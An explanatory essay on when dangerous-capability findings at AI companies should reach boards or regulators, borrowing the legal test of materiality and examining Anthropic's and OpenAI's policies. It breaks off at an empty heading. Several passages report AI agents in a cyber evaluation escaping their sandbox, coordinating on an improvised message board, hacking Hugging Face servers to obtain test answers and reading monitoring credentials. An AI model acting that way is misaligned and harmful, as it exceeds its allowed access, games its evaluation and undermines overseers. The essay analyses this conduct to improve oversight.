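# When a dangerous-capability finding should reach an AI company's board or a regulator

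## How findings arise and who can act on them

Companies that build the most advanced AI models test them for abilities that could help someone cause severe harm, such as making a biological weapon or breaking into computer networks. A finding is an evaluation result, an incident during testing or use, or any other observation that bears on whether a model could cause severe harm. Escalation means passing a finding to someone with more authority to act on it, inside the company or in government. Most findings stay with the team that made them, but a few reach senior managers, the board of directors or a government.

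Companies and lawmakers have only recently begun to write rules about which findings should be reported, and to whom. Accountants have faced a similar problem for much longer. The books of any large firm contain small errors and surprises, and someone has to decide which ones are material, meaning that investors need to know about them. How much of accounting practice could apply to AI depends on what a finding consists of and what its recipients can do.

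### Evaluations and incidents

A dangerous-capability evaluation measures what a model can do for someone who wants to cause harm, or what harm it can do by itself. It does not measure whether anyone will use that ability or whether the model's safeguards would stop them, and testers often remove the safeguards on purpose. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), a research agenda with more than 100 contributors, describes tests on "helpful-only" versions of models, which lack the usual safeguards that make a model refuse dangerous requests.

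In one biology test, for example, the tester asks a model for help with virology protocols, the step-by-step instructions for laboratory work with viruses, and compares its answers with those of specialists. Bengio and colleagues report that leading models already do better than PhD-level experts at this kind of help. A high score doesn't establish whether a person with little training could carry out the laboratory work with the model's help, so some companies also run uplift studies. One group attempts a task with the model, another attempts it without, and the uplift is the difference in how well they do. If 12 of 40 people succeed with the model and 8 of 40 succeed without it, the uplift is ten percentage points, though with groups that small the difference could easily be due to chance.

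In cybersecurity, testers put the model in a closed practice environment, ask it to find and exploit a weakness in a piece of software, and count how often it succeeds. ExploitGym, which OpenAI has used, is a test of this kind, according to Sabin (2026) in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out*. These results go out of date quickly. The UK's AI Security Institute reported in May 2026 that the length of the cyber tasks models can complete alone had been doubling every few months, according to *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a primer from the Washington think tank CSIS.

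Findings also come from outside the company. Developers increasingly rely on external evaluators, who often have little time and limited access to the model and to information about it (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026, *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*). An outside finding can therefore look weak because of these limits rather than because of the model itself.

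An incident is an unplanned event, in testing or in use, and the evidence is whatever the logs happened to record. In an evaluation, the tester picks the question in advance. The International AI Safety Report 2026 is a scientific review that the British government commissioned. According to IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*, it lists capability evaluations, which companies use to look for dangerous behaviour, separately from incident reporting, which they use to gather more evidence.

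A test can turn into an incident. In July 2026 OpenAI was running ExploitGym on models it had adjusted for the test to refuse cyber tasks less often. The models escaped the closed environment, reached the internet and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to get the test's solutions. In a statement, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called it a "significant security incident during evaluation of our models" (Fatimah, 2026, *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*). The test was spoiled as a measurement because the models had gone after the answers. But the break-in was better evidence of their cyber abilities than a score would have been, and OpenAI (2026) concluded from it that the cyber abilities seen in tests do carry over to real systems.

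A company needs criteria for deciding what to do about a test result. Some companies set these out in a frontier safety policy, which is a company's published rules for testing its most advanced models and acting on the results. METR, the research organisation that first proposed such policies, found in its survey *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) that twelve companies had published one by December 2025, and that nine of the policies contained capability thresholds. A capability threshold is a described level of dangerous ability at which the policy calls for stronger safeguards. A typical threshold for biology is the ability to give significant help to a person with basic scientific training who wants to make a known biological weapon.

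The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), a paper from an association of large AI developers, describes an "if-then" structure. If a model reaches a threshold, the company examines the risk more rigorously, adds protections, and assesses whether they are good enough for it to release the model or continue training it. Reaching a threshold means that the company can no longer rely on the model being too weak to cause serious harm, though harm will not necessarily follow.

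### From the tester to the regulator

Calder, an invented company, is nine weeks from releasing a new model. A tester runs the virology questions on a nearly finished version, which scores 61 per cent. Calder's previous model scored 38 per cent, and the specialists Calder paid to take the same test averaged 45 per cent.

The tester can check the marking, rerun the questions and write up the result. She can also stop a test if it starts to look dangerous, but she has no authority over anyone outside her team.

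She sends the result to the safety team, which decides what Calder tests next. The team looks for an ordinary explanation, such as test questions that had leaked into the model's training data, and finds none. It then spends most of a month on a small uplift study, in which novices with the model do somewhat better than novices without it. The team now suspects that the model has reached Calder's biology threshold, but it lacks the authority to decide whether it has.

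The internal safety committee can declare the threshold reached and set the safeguards that follow. Its members are senior people from research, security, law and policy. In some companies such a committee only recommends, and an executive decides. Calder's committee asks for better filters on biology questions. Engineers estimate that building them will take ten weeks, but the release is now five weeks away.

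Only the chief executive can move the release date, and he is the first person in the chain who answers to customers and investors for missing it. He may delay the release or go ahead on time with half-finished filters, and nobody below him can overrule him.

The board can order a delay and, as a last resort, remove the chief executive. To do either, directors need to know that the safety committee asked for ten weeks and got five, which is a different fact from the tester's original finding. They do not need to understand virology. But they meet only a few times a year and depend on what managers and staff choose to tell them.

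A regulator or other public authority can compel a company from outside. It can demand documents and, where the law allows, impose penalties. Sabin reported that after the Hugging Face break-in, the Alabama attorney general's office sent OpenAI a subpoena, a binding legal demand for evidence, and attorneys general of other states asked the company to preserve internal documents. A government can also examine more than one company. If Calder's model has this ability, a rival's model may have it too, and Calder's board has no authority over the rival.

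Companies arrange the steps differently. METR quotes one policy under which engineers tell the board immediately and another under which a working group decides what the board hears. Employees can also bypass them, and California's frontier AI law protects employees who report evidence of a catastrophic danger to the state's attorney general.

At each step up from the tester to the board, the people who receive a finding have more authority to act on it but see less of the detail. A director may see only one paragraph about the model answers that the tester read. Each step also takes time. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI's agents did much of their work at Hugging Face within 13 hours. That is too short for a finding to reach the board and a decision to come back, so the power to stop a test has to belong to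 people at the tester's level who will use it.

### Safeguards, the board and the government

People often ask only whether a finding is "serious", which combines at least three questions: whether it calls for stronger safeguards, whether the board should hear of it, and whether a government should.

Capability thresholds exist to determine what safeguards a model needs. The board should know about a finding if the directors need it to supervise the people who run the company. Whether a government should know depends on what is at stake for people outside the company and on whether a public authority could do anything useful with the information. Legal duties to report are narrower, since a law may not cover findings that a government would very much like to know about.

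Small changes to the Calder story show that whether a model needs safeguards is a separate question from who should hear about a finding and how soon. If the committee had declared the threshold reached, but engineers had built and tested the filters months before, the model would still need those safeguards, but the board could read about the finding in the next quarterly report. If the model had scored a harmless 20 per cent, but the tester's manager had told her to leave out the questions it did best on, that evidence wouldn't justify a new safeguard. The board should still hear of the manager's instruction within days, because it puts every other score from that team in doubt. If the model found an unknown flaw in hospital software during a cyber test, a government cybersecurity agency would need to know urgently, whatever the directors thought of the finding.

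A finding can be serious enough to change a product launch even when the company's written policy does not require the change. In April 2026 Anthropic published the system card (the technical report that accompanies a new model) for Claude Mythos Preview. Because of the model's large increase in capabilities, the company withheld it from general release and offered it only to a limited set of partners for defensive cybersecurity work. According to a sentence from the card, quoted in a comment on the LessWrong post *Anthropic is really pushing the frontier*, this decision did not stem from the requirements of Anthropic's frontier safety policy. A company that told its board only about findings that triggered its policy's requirements would have had no reason to report these.

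An event can deserve a board's attention and still fall outside a government's reporting rules. OpenAI regularly briefed its board's Safety and Security Committee on the new controls it added after the break-in, and the committee oversaw the review. But as Constantin noted, Europe's reporting rules may not cover the model that carried out most of the break-in, because it was an internal research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release.

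### Silence and flooding

Whoever decides on escalation can fail by keeping quiet about something serious, or by sending up so much trivia that nobody reads it.

A worrying finding can easily go unreported without anyone acting in bad faith. A company that discovers worrying behaviour in a model might escalate it quickly or play it down to get on with other priorities, as Bengio and colleagues observe, and much of the eventual risk depends on which it does. A decision not to escalate can look ordinary, as it did in the weeks before the Hugging Face break-in. According to Sabin, an internal team at OpenAI had noticed around the end of May that agents were using an improvised message board and that some were reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, which responders traced to agents using the message board to move through the network. The on-call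 staff judged that the evaluation did not need to stop. In July the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, and inside OpenAI they read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for OpenAI's own security monitoring tool.

OpenAI later conceded that "some early signals identified in this report could have triggered an earlier response". The staff on call had the authority to stop the test, but an alert in late June looks different to someone who also knows what another team saw a month earlier, and connecting the two is a job for someone who oversees both teams. When a finding isn't escalated, the people who could spend money on it, delay a product or warn outsiders never get to decide whether to do so, and in this case Hugging Face had no say either.

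Sending every finding to the board or a regulator would leave them too little time for the ones that matter. Suppose Calder's testers record 300 odd results a month, of which three matter. A board that sets aside two hours for them has 24 seconds for each. It will skim them and soon ask management for a summary, so the people the board is meant to supervise will again choose what it hears. A regulator that takes reports from several companies will have even more to read. Writing up trivial results also leaves testers less time for testing, and testers whose reports go unread stop taking care over them. Even the decision of 27 June is hard to judge fairly without knowing how many similar alerts had come to nothing.

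Bengio and colleagues use the International AI Safety Report's term "evidence dilemma" for a related problem across AI safety: early measures against an emerging risk may prove unnecessary or ineffective, but waiting for clear evidence can lead to the systematic neglect of some risks. The Frontier Model Forum presents the if-then structure as a way to avoid both spending on safeguards too early and adding them too late.

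That dilemma concerns acting on a risk, though, and reporting a risk is much less disruptive. An hour of a director's time is a far smaller burden than a ten-week delay, so a report can rest on weaker evidence than a decision to hold back a release. On the day the tester saw 61 per cent, she had enough evidence for a short note to the chief executive but far too little to stop the launch. This argument holds for a single finding but weakens as the number of reports grows.

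## What "material" means in financial reporting

A company with many findings needs a test for deciding which ones to report. American securities lawyers take their test from *TSC Industries, Inc. v. Northway, Inc.* (1976), a U.S. Supreme Court case about a takeover.

In 1969 National Industries bought 34 per cent of the voting shares of another company, TSC, and put five nominees on TSC's ten-member board. The board then agreed to sell TSC's assets to National in return for National shares and warrants, which are rights to buy more shares later at a fixed price. The two companies recommended the deal to TSC's shareholders in a proxy statement, the document that asks shareholders for their votes. Northway, one of the shareholders, sued because the statement omitted that one National executive chaired TSC's board and another chaired its executive committee. It also omitted that the investment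 bank, which had called the deal fair, valued National's warrants well below their market price.

The court of appeals sided with Northway on these omissions and counted as material every fact that a reasonable shareholder "might" consider important. The Supreme Court thought this too broad, because managers afraid of being sued would "bury the shareholders in an avalanche of trivial information". It held instead that an omitted fact is material if there is a "substantial likelihood that a reasonable ..." when voting. Courts later applied the same test to purchases and sales of shares, so lawyers usually speak of the reasonable investor.

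### Three phrases in the test

The reasonable investor is hypothetical, so it does not matter whether Northway itself cared about the chairmanships or whether National's managers thought them worth mentioning. A judge or jury has to decide what a reasonable shareholder would infer from the facts and how much those inferences would matter to him. The Court called these "delicate assessments" and gave no formula for them.

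"Substantial likelihood" describes how sure one must be that the fact would matter to that person. The U.S. Supreme Court set the level above a bare possibility and below proof that he would have voted differently; it is enough that the fact would have carried real weight in his thinking. The likelihood concerns the reader's reaction and not the event. If a factory has a one in fifty chance of burning down because its sprinklers don't work, a fire is unlikely, but an investor would almost certainly want to know about the sprinklers. (For uncertain events, courts weigh the probability together with the magnitude.)

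The "total mix" is all the information the reader already has, and a new fact is material only if it would significantly alter that mix. The proxy statement had prominently disclosed National's 34 per cent stake, its five nominees and the posts they held at National, so shareholders could see that National had influence over TSC. The Court would not say that the two chairmanships obviously added anything important.

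The warrants show how much the importance of an omitted fact can depend on the other information available. At market prices on 7 November 1969, a shareholder would receive National securities worth $16.19 for each ordinary TSC share, 22 per cent more than the share's own price. With the warrants valued at the bank's figure of $3.50 instead of $5.25, the premium fell to 2 per cent, which makes the omission look serious. But TSC's share price had risen since the companies set the terms in early October, perhaps because investors had heard about the deal. At the October prices, the premium was 14 per cent even with the warrants valued at $3.50. The Court left it to a trial to decide whether the statement had misled anyone.

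The Court said that courts should resolve doubts about a fact's importance in favour of shareholders, because managers control what goes into a proxy statement. It also said that leaving out the 34 per cent stake and the five nominees would have made the statement materially misleading whether or not National really controlled TSC. A fact can therefore be material because it suggests something that nobody has yet established. On that reasoning, a test result suggesting that a model has reached a capability threshold could be material while the safety committee is still arguing about whether it has.

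The bodies that write accounting standards now define "material" in similar terms, though they wavered somewhat over how likely an error must be to affect the reader. The Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB), which sets American standards, said in its Concepts Statement No. 2 (1980) that an omission or misstatement was material if its magnitude, given the surrounding circumstances, made it "probable that the judgment of a reasonable person" relying on the report would have been changed or influenced. In 2010 the board loosened the definition to cover omissions or misstatements that "could influence" decisions. In 2018 it restored the 1980 wording, which it still uses.

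The International Accounting Standards Board (IASB), whose standards apply in most other large economies, also stopped using "could" on its own in its definition in 2018. Information is now material if omitting, misstating or obscuring it "could reasonably be expected to influence" the decisions of a report's primary users, meaning present and potential investors, lenders and other creditors. The IASB assumes that these users know a reasonable amount about business and read with care. The word "obscuring" also covers a company that discloses an important fact but hides it among unimportant ones, which is the problem the Supreme Court described as an avalanche.

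### Size, significance and safety

Under the FASB's definition, whether an item is "material" depends on its size in light of the circumstances. A $20,000 payment is immaterial in the accounts of a multinational company, unless it was a bribe to a minister. Accountants use five per cent as a rule of thumb, and the American securities regulator, the SEC, publishes a list of factors that can make a smaller item material.

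A fact also doesn't have to be statistically significant to be material. A result is statistically significant if chance alone would rarely produce one so extreme. Matrixx, which sold a cold remedy, had received reports that some users lost their sense of smell. Investors sued because the company had not told them, and Matrixx argued that the reports were too few to be statistically significant. The Supreme Court ruled against Matrixx in 2011 and returned to the question of the total mix, as the law firm WilmerHale describes in *Supreme Court Rejects "Bright-Line" Materiality Rule in Securities Cases*.

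The same holds for an uplift study. If 12 of 40 participants succeed with the model and 8 of 40 succeed without it, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about three times in ten. A scientific journal might well reject the result, but a director who already knew that the model beat specialists on virology questions could reasonably want to hear about it. Conversely, in a study with many thousands of participants, a difference of half a percentage point may be statistically significant but of no use to a director.

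Managers' views of what is important are also a poor guide to what is material. Research staff may be delighted by a record mathematics score that doesn't affect any decision the board must make. An executive who has moved dozens of launch dates may regard cutting safety work from ten weeks to five as ordinary scheduling, while a director might see it very differently.

Materiality is a test of what a reader needs to know. It doesn't settle how much risk is acceptable, though an AI company could easily mistake it for a safety limit. A bridge must close when its load exceeds the safety limit, but a company may report a material loss and carry on as before. More worryingly, a finding can be immaterial even when the danger is serious. Suppose a board already knows that a model can help novices with a biological weapon, and a fifth test confirms it. The fifth result may well be immaterial because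 it hardly alters the total mix of information, but the model is as dangerous as before. A report of "no material findings this quarter" can therefore be accurate even when the model shouldn't be released.

### Carrying the test over to AI findings

The case for using this test on dangerous-capability findings rests on four premises:

1. A finding has users whom the company can identify.
2. Those users face a decision that the finding could affect.
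3. It is possible to imagine a reasonable user of that kind.
4. People inside the company can judge what that user would want to know.

If all four premises hold, a company can sort its findings by asking whether a reasonable reader would probably consider each one important, given what the reader already knows. The premises hold better for a director than for a regulator, but none holds perfectly for either.

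A company knows exactly who its directors are, which isn't true of its investors, though the directors' decisions are harder to define. TSC's shareholders had one vote on one proposal. A director sometimes faces a choice like that, such as whether to back the ten-week delay that the safety committee at Calder, the invented company, asked for. But much of a director's work is supervision, with no vote pending. For the test to cover that work, "decision" has to include asking management a hard question, calling an extra meeting or paying for an outside check. That makes the test looser, since almost any odd result could prompt a question.

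It is hard to judge what a reasonable director would want to be told, because that depends on what he already knows. A director who knows no biology would not miss a score of 61 per cent on virology questions, since it would mean nothing to him, while a virologist may want to read every answer. The accounting boards assume a reader who knows a reasonable amount and reads with care. That is a sensible compromise, but somebody then has to explain the score in terms such a director can use.

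Unlike the reasonable investor, real directors can also tell the company what they want to hear about, and Calder could ask its whole board in an afternoon. A list of their requests probably works better than an imagined reader for familiar kinds of findings. It fails with unfamiliar ones, which is where the imagined reader is most useful. For example, a board that wrote its list in early 2026 might not have thought to include AI agents leaving each other notes on an improvised message board, as OpenAI's agents did before the Hugging Face break-in.

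When the materiality test is applied to reports to a board, its weakest premise is that insiders can judge what a director would want to know. Calder's tester understands the score but has never met the board, while the chief executive knows the directors well but has a launch date to keep. The U.S. Supreme Court dealt with the same conflict of interest by resolving doubts in the shareholders' favour, and any manager who left out a fact knew that a jury might later review that decision. Inside an AI company there is usually no jury, so the nearest substitute is to have someone who isn't responsible for the release date decide what to report, and to keep a record of what that person withholds.

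It can be hard even to identify which regulator should receive a finding. A flaw in hospital software, a biology result and an attempt to hide test scores could each interest a different public body. It is even less clear what decision the finding would inform, because an agency that cannot stop a release can still warn hospitals, question other developers or ask for a new law. A body whose job is to understand a whole industry will also find a great many facts important, so it would receive nearly everything under a test of importance alone. But an agency can write down what it wants and make that binding, so a company has less need to imagine what a reasonable regulator would consider important.

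The "total mix" is the hardest part of the test to apply to these findings. A company can tell what a new finding would add to a director's knowledge of a model, because almost all of that knowledge came from the company, but it can't tell what a regulator has heard from other developers. Calder might discover that its model can get round a common safeguard, judge the trick minor and leave it out of its report. If two rivals had reported the same trick that month, the agency would have considered a third report very important. Even a careful insider who applies the test honestly will get cases like this wrong, because they can't see the other reports.

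### Investors and everyone else

The materiality test was designed for investors, whose losses are limited. Someone who buys $10,000 of shares can lose at most $10,000. She can also spread her money over many companies, pay less for shares that look risky, and sue for compensation if managers misled her. People harmed by an engineered disease would not have accepted the risk in exchange for a lower price, and they may never have heard of the company. The IASB's framework acknowledges that regulators and the public may find financial reports useful, but it does not require companies to write the reports for them.

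Replacing the investor with a reader who cares about harm to outsiders answers only part of this objection. That reader would consider even weak evidence of a catastrophe important, so the evidence would meet the test. But the Court also weighed the risk of leaving out something that matters against the risk of including something that doesn't, and it did so for investors, who can recover money. When an omission could kill people and an unnecessary report takes an hour of a director's time, the balance should shift toward reporting. The "might" standard that the Court rejected may be about right for a board deciding on a dangerous model, provided that the reports are few enough for the directors to read.

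Anthropic's recent filings show what a test written for investors does and does not bring out. On 26 October 2026 the company filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which an American company submits before it sells shares to the public. One capability threshold in Anthropic's safety policy concerns AI that automates research, and one way to meet it is for AI's contribution to double the pace at which AI improves. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) tracks the wording through successive filings. On 2 November Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. On 10 November it said it had met the threshold, based on its expectations of future models and its overall rate of progress rather than on what it had seen in current models. Two days later Zinner could find no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page.

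The public therefore learned of an important safety determination from a share prospectus. This counts in favour of the investors' test, which can bring out facts that outsiders need too. But the filing did not identify the future models, say how much acceleration Anthropic expected from them, or give a date. An investor can put a rough price on such a warning, but a safety researcher would want the forecasts behind it. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, complained that the original filing mentioned existential risk only briefly and played down the danger. He would like the company to say much more about such risks. His complaint fairly describes what outsiders got, but it doesn't show that Anthropic broke any rule, because a prospectus is for people deciding whether to buy shares.

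A second objection is that people learn to apply the test from evidence that averted catastrophes don't provide. When a company corrects its accounts, the share price usually moves, and lawyers and economists can use the movement to argue about how much the missing fact mattered. The signal is noisy, but auditors and judges have thousands of such cases to learn from. By contrast, if Calder delays its launch to finish the biology filters and no attack follows, nobody can tell whether the filters stopped one. Keeping quiet and launching on time would look wise if no attack followed.

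Later events do show whether some findings mattered. OpenAI's staff learned within weeks that the alert of 27 June had mattered. But a company can't wait to find out this way when the harm would be catastrophic. The objection doesn't change the definition, since whether a fact is material depends on what people know at the time, but it does make it harder to trust anyone to apply the definition well. A company could get some of the missing feedback by showing an outsider the findings it held back and asking which ones the outsider would have wanted.

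### A reasonable safety researcher

Anthropic has already borrowed the test for a narrower purpose, to decide when a public report has been redacted too heavily. Under its frontier safety policy, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, with some passages redacted. Version 3.4 of the policy, which took effect on 8 July 2026 and was still current in mid-November, defines a report as "significantly redacted" if it leaves out something that "a reasonable external safety researcher would consider important" when judging the overall level of risk, and if, as a result, someone who has only the public version cannot properly decide whether Anthropic's conclusions are right.

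The first half of Anthropic's wording is very close to the test in the TSC case, and also uses "would" rather than "might". The reader is no longer an investor, which answers part of the objection about outsiders. The second half makes the test harder to satisfy. TSC's shareholders had to show only that the missing facts would have mattered to them, not that the omission had spoiled their ability to judge the deal. Under Anthropic's wording, an important omission does not count if the public can still form a view.

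The judgement is made by insiders or people close to them: the chief executive, the officer responsible for the policy, the board, or the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps choose the directors. As a check, Anthropic promises to show the unredacted report to at least 200 employees, who can object. The label alone does not make outside review compulsory. The report must also cover "highly capable" models, meaning those past the threshold for automated research. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (2026), an analysis of an earlier version of the policy by the AI governance research group GovAI, called this a very high bar. A report could redact most of its evidence on biological weapons and need no outside reviewer if none of its models had crossed the research threshold. Since April the Trust has been able to request a review anyway, but Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* noted that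 it had not done so for the August report.

That report is a good test of the wording. In the public version of its *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its progress, but by less than the threshold of a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version. Its central estimate was just under two, and it thought this was more likely too high than too low, but it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR, which had access to the private version, calculated from the figures in it that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

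A reasonable safety researcher would surely consider that sentence important, because "less than two" and "plausibly more than two" are different answers to whether the company had reached its own threshold. It is debatable whether the omission also meets the second half of the test. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, so the missing sentence did not overturn the main conclusion. But METR had access to the private report when it reached that view, and it also thought the models had plausibly crossed the threshold. Readers of the public version could not have known how close the judgment was.

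The rule is also circular. It requires outside review only once Anthropic concludes that a model has crossed the research threshold, and the sentence missing from the public version was about whether that had happened. Anthropic gave METR access although this rule did not require it to. The November determination made the rule harder to apply. Anthropic declared the threshold met based on future models, but, as Zinner pointed out, it reported in the system card for its newest model that this model had probably not met it. Under a literal reading of the rule, the company has reached the threshold but may still have no "highly capable" model. This may not matter in practice, because the policy separately plans for outside review of Risk Reports once the threshold is met.

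Even a material fact may have to stay secret. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a separate study that METR published alongside its review, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could speed up other AI developers. If that is right, publishing the evidence could add to the danger the assessment was meant to measure, a problem companies seldom face when they publish their accounts. METR was still free to publish its overall conclusions and to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them.

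## What company policies send to the board

Companies wrote their frontier safety policies mainly to settle which safeguards a model needs. When a model reaches a capability threshold, staff work on safeguards, executives approve them, and the directors hear about the approval. The directors therefore often learn of a finding through a decision about safeguards, and a serious finding that leads to no such decision may never reach them.

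Anthropic and OpenAI both set out their thresholds in tables. Next to each threshold, Anthropic lists the protections it plans to use and those it recommends to the whole industry. For a model that could help people with basic technical training make a chemical or biological weapon, these include filters, access controls and measures to prevent theft of the model. None of the entries is about telling the board.

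OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds, High and Critical, in each of three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before it releases a model that reaches High. If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI needs adequate safeguards during development too, and must halt further development until it has worked out what they should be. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI decided that its Astra model might have reached Critical in cybersecurity and extended its monitoring of the model in response, according to the company's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026).

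### Anthropic

Anthropic's directors learn about dangerous capabilities mainly from the company's periodic Risk Report. Staff specialists draft it and ask colleagues, and usually some outsiders, to criticise it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who runs the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and what Anthropic will do with the models it covers. After approving the report, they must "promptly" send it to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, with their decision and the internal feedback.

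The feedback may be the most useful part for a director. If Calder followed Anthropic's rule, its board would receive an engineer's written objection to getting five weeks for ten weeks' work, along with the decision she objected to. The directors would still see the objection only after the chief executive had decided. They might not see it until after the launch, because Anthropic doesn't publish a Risk Report with each new model.

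In one situation the board and the Trust must approve the report, not just receive it. Suppose Anthropic concludes that AI across the industry poses a high risk, but wants to go ahead because rivals' models are already so dangerous that its own would add little risk. If this argument plays a major role in the decision, the two executives can't approve the report alone. Requiring a second opinion here is sensible, since executives who are racing a competitor will find the argument easy to believe. But the policy doesn't specify who decides whether the argument played a "major role", and in practice it will probably be the same two executives.

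Each Risk Report covers Anthropic's models up to a date that may be 30 days before publication, and the next report may come six months later. A finding made the day after the cut-off could therefore take about seven months to reach the board through these reports. The Trust should hear sooner, because since April 2026 Anthropic has promised it regular briefings on training, capability evaluations and safeguards, but the policy doesn't promise the board the same.

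Anthropic has a faster rule for some models that it uses only internally. If it determines that such a model could pose risks well beyond those of every model it has publicly analysed, it must publish an analysis within 30 days. The rule covers only the risk that a model sabotages work it is trusted with and the risk that it dramatically speeds up research, so it would not apply to an internal model that had become much better at designing viruses. The 30 days start when the company makes this determination, not when it gets the test result, so time spent debating what the result means does not count. The rule does not require Anthropic to send the analysis to its directors before publishing it.

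The board's most direct source of bad news is probably the system for reporting breaches of the policy. Employees can report a possible breach anonymously and can choose someone other than the Responsible Scaling Officer to receive the report. If the report concerns that officer's conduct, at least one recipient must be a director. In March 2026 Anthropic (2026) also published a way for employees to ask informally whether something might be a violation. The company investigates each report and updates the board every quarter on all of them, including those it could not substantiate. Otherwise, managers could keep an awkward complaint from the directors by deciding it was unfounded.

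If Anthropic substantiates a report and determines that it involves "a material safety risk", it must notify the board promptly rather than wait for the end of the quarter. The policy does not define "material". If the word has its financial meaning, a risk is material when a reasonable director would consider it important. If it just means "large", fewer reports will qualify. The Calder manager who told a tester to leave out the questions a model did best on created no large risk that anyone could point to, but a director would want to know about it. The board would hear of the instruction within days under the financial meaning, but might not hear until the end of the quarter if "material" means "large".

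Either way, this rule applies only if someone has broken the policy. If a model turns out to be far more dangerous than anyone expected but every employee has followed the policy, there is no breach to report.

### OpenAI

OpenAI runs automated tests on every model its framework covers before deploying it. Staff compile the results in a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee of leaders from across the company. The group can decide whether the model has crossed a threshold or ask for deeper research, such as laboratory studies or testing by human experts. If the model needs safeguards, the group also judges whether they are good enough.

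The group only makes recommendations. OpenAI's chief executive, or someone he designates, makes the final decision and may accept any remaining risk. He or his designee also appoints the group's members to one-year terms and can decide without the group's participation. OpenAI specifies that the group cannot "filibuster". This helps in an emergency, when waiting for a committee could be dangerous, but it also means that the people best placed to object to a decision are appointed by the person making it.

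OpenAI's board exercises oversight through its Safety and Security Committee, which has "visibility into processes" and can review decisions and require reports from management. The board can reverse a decision or order a different course. These are strong powers, stronger on paper than those Anthropic's board has over an ordinary Risk Report. But directors can use them only on decisions they know about, and the framework neither names findings that management must report to them nor sets a deadline for reporting. At Calder, a committee with these powers could have demanded the engineers' ten-week estimate, but only if a member had thought to ask for it.

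The framework also has a fast track for a risk of severe harm that develops quickly. The Safety Advisory Group can review the report urgently, and its chair should coordinate an immediate response with the company's leadership. The fast track does not require anyone to alert the board, though this is presumably when directors would most want to be alerted.

On 28 May 2026 OpenAI added a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet its obligations under California's frontier AI law and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. OpenAI says the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation of its approach. The newer framework describes an AI Safety Incident Response Plan. When somebody detects a possible incident, staff decide how severe it is, notify "appropriate internal teams", investigate, and check whether any law obliges OpenAI to report it. OpenAI's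 public outline of the plan has no rule for telling the board, though the full plan may include one.

OpenAI promises to present material updates of its governance framework to the Safety and Security Committee, which is now part of the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation's board, and to the board of OpenAI Ireland Limited, the subsidiary responsible for compliance with the European code. That includes important changes to the rules on incidents, but the published text makes no equally firm promise to tell directors about an important incident.

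OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) lets employees who think a safety problem needs more attention take it to the compliance team, anonymously if they prefer. The team consults experts and may pass the concern to senior leadership, the Safety Advisory Group or the Safety and Security Committee "as appropriate". It aims to find out whether the right people are making the decision with enough information. That is worth checking for any finding, but compliance staff are left to judge which concerns should reach a director.

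Under the same policy, OpenAI aims to acknowledge a report of ordinary misconduct, such as fraud or harassment, within two business days and normally to give an update within 30 days. For a safety concern, it promises only to follow up when the review is over. The company defends this looser process by saying that safety questions involve honest disagreement and a lot of context. That is often true. An employee who thinks a test was badly designed may be wrong, and a formal investigation would be a poor way to find out. But some safety concerns are urgent, and the company could set a deadline for deciding whether to tell the committee without first settling the scientific argument.

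A finding can also fail to rise to the level at which any of these rules apply. On 4 July 2026, OpenAI's agents crashed an internal software service. The security team opened an incident the next day, fixed the weakness it found and rebuilt the service, and the cyber tests resumed. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the leaders handling the incident did not know about the message board that another team had noticed in May. A rule about telling directors would not have helped, since these leaders had not heard about it themselves. OpenAI has since promised clearer rules for escalation and for who can stop a run.

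### The Preparedness team

OpenAI's Preparedness team assessed whether the company's models posed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain those risks. On 17 August 2026 the press reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team. According to the Financial Times, this happened at the end of July, weeks after the break-in at Hugging Face (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). The team's work went to senior staff in existing teams, with separate people responsible for biological and cyber risks, and OpenAI described the change as streamlining.

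OpenAI disputed this the next day. "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," a spokesperson told Constantin, and added that the research leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. The Financial Times did not withdraw its report.

Neither side disputes that different people now lead the work on different risks. They disagree largely about whether those people still form a team. For escalation, that label matters less than whether someone below the executives sees the findings from all three areas. Constantin concluded that no single team now did. OpenAI's reply suggests that Jain does, or at least that the three leaders each report to her. Specialists may understand their own results better than a central team would. But a modest cyber result and a modest self-improvement result can be worrying together, and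 directors now depend heavily on Jain and the Safety Advisory Group to notice such combinations.

### Five companies compared

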